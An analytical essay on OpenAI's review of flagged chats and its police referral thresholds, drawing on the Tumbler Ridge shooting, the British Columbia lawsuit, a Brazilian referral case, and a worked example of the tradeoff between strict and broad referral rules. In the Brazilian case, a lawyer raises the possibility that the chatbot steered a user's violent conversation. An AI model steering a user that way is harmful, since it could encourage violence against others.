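OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how the company reviews possible misuse. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and matching software scan for signs of it. When they flag an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer examines the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, ban the user or escalate it. Investigators assess escalated cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. If the conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

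According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, which covers an earlier OpenAI post, ChatGPT itself directs people who write about hurting themselves towards help, while human reviewers handle threats to others.

The April post does not give thresholds, error rates or the number of reviewers. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI for revealing so little about a system the company says reduces violence.

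OpenAI reports sexual images of children to the CyberTipline, a reporting centre run by an American non-profit. Its *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. On 16 November, the company introduced an image classifier whose scores help reviewers choose what to examine first. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in early tests, the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% and still found about as many abusive ones as the existing system. OpenAI also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flagged images makes the abusive share about 1.9 times as high (1/0.52). Neither figure shows how many abusive images both systems miss.

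### What a private chat lacks

Anyone who sees a threat on Facebook can report it. But usually only the user sees a chat with ChatGPT, so if the classifier misses a threat there, no one else is likely to report it.

Predicted views can't help rank private chats, because these chats have no audience. Under Meta's formula, their order would depend only on severity and likelihood. Any resulting harm would happen outside the chat.

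The larger difference is that a chat reviewer has to predict what a person will do. A death threat posted under someone's photo breaks the rules whether or not the writer means it, but in a chat the same words could come from a thriller, a nightmare or a real plan. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, points out in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that any detection system needs some threshold for telling role-play and fantasy from serious intent. The reviewer often has to judge from a pattern across several conversations in which no single message looks dangerous.

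Nobody may ever find out whether the prediction was right. If a reviewer dismisses a case and nothing happens, the user may have been harmless or may have abandoned a plan. A police visit that is followed by no attack may have prevented one, or it may have frightened someone who was only writing fiction.

### Tumbler Ridge

Police said that on 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school, and died by suicide.

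The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI's abuse detection had identified the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but concluded that the case fell short of its threshold, an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It banned the account, and contacted the police only after the shooting.

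OpenAI's software therefore flagged the account about eight months ahead, though a single account is little evidence of how many dangerous users the software misses. The flag also reached people who could act on it, and they discussed calling the police, so a more accurate classifier or a higher place in the queue would not have changed what happened next. The case did not go to the police because people applying a particular rule decided against referring it.

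That rule required the danger to be imminent as well as credible. Someone can be serious about an attack without having chosen a date, so a reviewer could apply the rule correctly and still not refer someone who later kills. The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* reports OpenAI's statement that it would have referred the account under guidelines it adopted after June 2025. This also suggests that the problem was the rule rather than the software, although OpenAI made that judgement with hindsight.

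The ban also had a drawback, because OpenAI could no longer see what she wrote on that account. Other organisations had also seen warning signs. Roblox, the gaming company, had banned her account over a game about a shooting spree, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), and the police had dealt with her over her mental health. A referral might have led officers to connect these facts, but it is unknown whether they would have done so or could have stopped her.

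### What the lawsuits allege

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that staff recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders rejected the advice (Varona, 2026, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). It also alleges that Altman was among those who overruled the staff, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

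The suit also alleges that Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through another account, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). If so, OpenAI failed to recognise a returning banned user and missed a second chance to consider her case. The legal claims are negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* quotes the province's assertion that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the deaths.

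These are allegations. If the first is true, and executives refused to call the police when staff who had read the chats wanted to, OpenAI needs to change who has the final say, and a new rule might not be enough. The chats would help outsiders judge the allegations, but British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

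Victims' families have brought separate suits. Their lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss these suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

### What OpenAI changed

After the shooting, Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, told OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. He also told the company to review cases it had flagged earlier and make sure it reported them properly to the RCMP. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

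The April policy keeps the words "imminent and credible", but a case can now qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria raised the number. OpenAI also didn't say which countries the referrals went to or how many led to arrests.

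Two hundred referrals a quarter is a little over two a day. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week in February, so the company refers roughly one person each quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users. Like the flag rates discussed earlier, this rate is compatible with almost any precision.

OpenAI says its newer rules would have caught Van Rootselaar's account, and its current rules produce hundreds of referrals a quarter. If both statements are right, reporting every case that looked as alarming as hers may have been manageable, which bears on the families' claim about "thousands". This inference is rough, because the rules may have changed more than once and OpenAI may have had a backlog of older cases.

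Referrals are also easy to confuse with requests that governments send to OpenAI. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. It received 10 in the previous six months and disclosed data in response to one of those 10, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

The October announcement also included milder measures. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. These measures can reasonably have a lower threshold than a call to the police, because a mistake does the user less harm. But users can learn from an ended chat which topics trigger the system,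 and if they move to another chatbot, OpenAI won't see any further warning signs.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first will appear in early 2027 and cover July to December 2026. Rijo points out that the company hasn't committed to publishing any particular statistics. The most useful would be how many flagged chats people read, how many they referred to the police in each country, and what the police found.

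### The farmer in Espírito Santo

OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police said that in chats over about two months, the farmer had discussed killing his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The police arrested him on 19 June, so the referral came before the third quarter and can't be one of the 200.

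*ChatGPT'ye oğlunu öldürmek istediğini söyledi ve tutuklandı*, a Turkish version of a BBC News Brasil report, says police believed that the man planned to kill his son by the 20th. In his house they found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances. The head of the state's cybercrime police said that officers had confirmed everything OpenAI passed on. The man denies wanting to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, which the report attributes to delays in the investigation. Prosecutors had not charged him by the time of the report in September.

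The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for nearly two months over a fantasy. Even the forensic tests may not settle which, because he could have meant what he wrote without having any poison in his house.

The police also received only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, according to Yeniçağ's *Oğlunun canına kıyacaktı*. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, said that the full exchange could show whether the chatbot merely answered him or steered the conversation. OpenAI did not explain the omission to the BBC. It could fairly easily send both sides of the relevant chats, though that would expose more of a user's private conversation.

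After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told CityNews that it tries not to over-enforce because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. Leyton-Brown expects stricter reporting to produce more wrongful flags, and recalls that automatic reports of child abuse images have implicated parents who had photographed a child in the bath. Specialists in digital law quoted in LBCI's *عرضتُ 50 ألفاً ليقتله... محادثة مع ChatGPT تكشف والد حاول قتل طفله* want clear rules that limit intervention to direct and concrete threats.

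Users lose privacy before anyone calls the police, because a stranger reads the chat to decide whether to call. OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but a user who described a violent daydream to a chatbot may object to any person reading it.

### A very rare threat in numbers

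Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people use a chatbot in a quarter and that 100 of them are planning a serious attack. A classifier flags 80 of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Only about one flag in 1,250 is then correct. If each review takes five minutes, a fairly small team of about 17 full-time reviewers could check every flag that quarter.

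The company can then choose between two referral rules. Under the strict rule, reviewers refer 30 of the 80 flagged planners and one in 5,000 of the flagged harmless users. Under the broad rule, they refer 60 planners and one harmless user in 500:

| | Strict rule | Broad rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planners referred | 30 | 60 |
| Harmless people referred | 20 | 200 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 60% | 23% |
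| Planners not referred | 70 | 40 |

The broad rule refers 30 more planners and 180 more harmless people to the police, or six wrongful referrals for each additional planner. The number of wrongful referrals per prevented attack is higher, because many planners never attack and the police can't stop everyone who would. If one planner in ten would otherwise go through with it, and the police stop half of those they hear about, referring the 30 extra planners prevents 1.5 attacks, with 120 wrongful referrals for each. Most people would probably accept six distressing visits to stop one school shooting, and 120 may still be worth it, depending on how many people an attack would kill and on whether the police only ask a few questions or make an arrest, which does far more harm.

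If 10 of the 100 million users were planners, the broad rule would refer six of them and 200 harmless people, so only 3% of its referrals would be correct.

Under either rule, reviewers read the chats of 100,000 harmless users. To reduce that number, the company would have to raise the classifier's threshold or build a better classifier.

### Trying out a new referral rule

A company could test the broad rule in shadow by having reviewers keep deciding under the strict rule while also recording what they would have decided under the broad one. After three months, the company would know that the broad rule adds 210 referrals. It could also see which countries and languages they come from, how long the decisions take, and how often two reviewers disagree when they judge the same chat separately.

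The trial couldn't divide the 210 people into 30 planners and 180 harmless users. That division is the main thing the company needs to know, and reviewers can only guess at it from the chats. Waiting to see who attacks doesn't help much, since only three of the 210 would eventually do so on the assumptions above. If the company saw no attacks, the rule of 3/*n* would give an upper bound of 3/210, or 1.4%, so it still couldn't rule out the expected three. It might also miss an attack because it had already banned the user or didn't know their real name.

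Finding serious harm in a silent run is also a more serious moral problem here, because a reviewer would read a chat, conclude that the police should be contacted under the new rule, and take no action.

The company could avoid most of this by applying the new rule to closed cases, much as Solomon asked OpenAI to do with the cases it had flagged earlier. Staff could immediately refer anyone who still seemed dangerous. For older cases, they could also search for later arrests or convictions if they know who the user was. Reviewers shouldn't know how a case ended when they apply the rule, or they will find warning signs in every chat that preceded a crime. As with bail, the results would be most reliable for users nobody had acted on, because a police visit may have changed what the others did next.

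Neither kind of test would show how users behave once they know that the company refers more people to the police. Some who are planning violence will stop writing about it. People who are frightened by violent thoughts they don't want to act on may stop too, and ChatGPT can't direct them to help if they never mention those thoughts.
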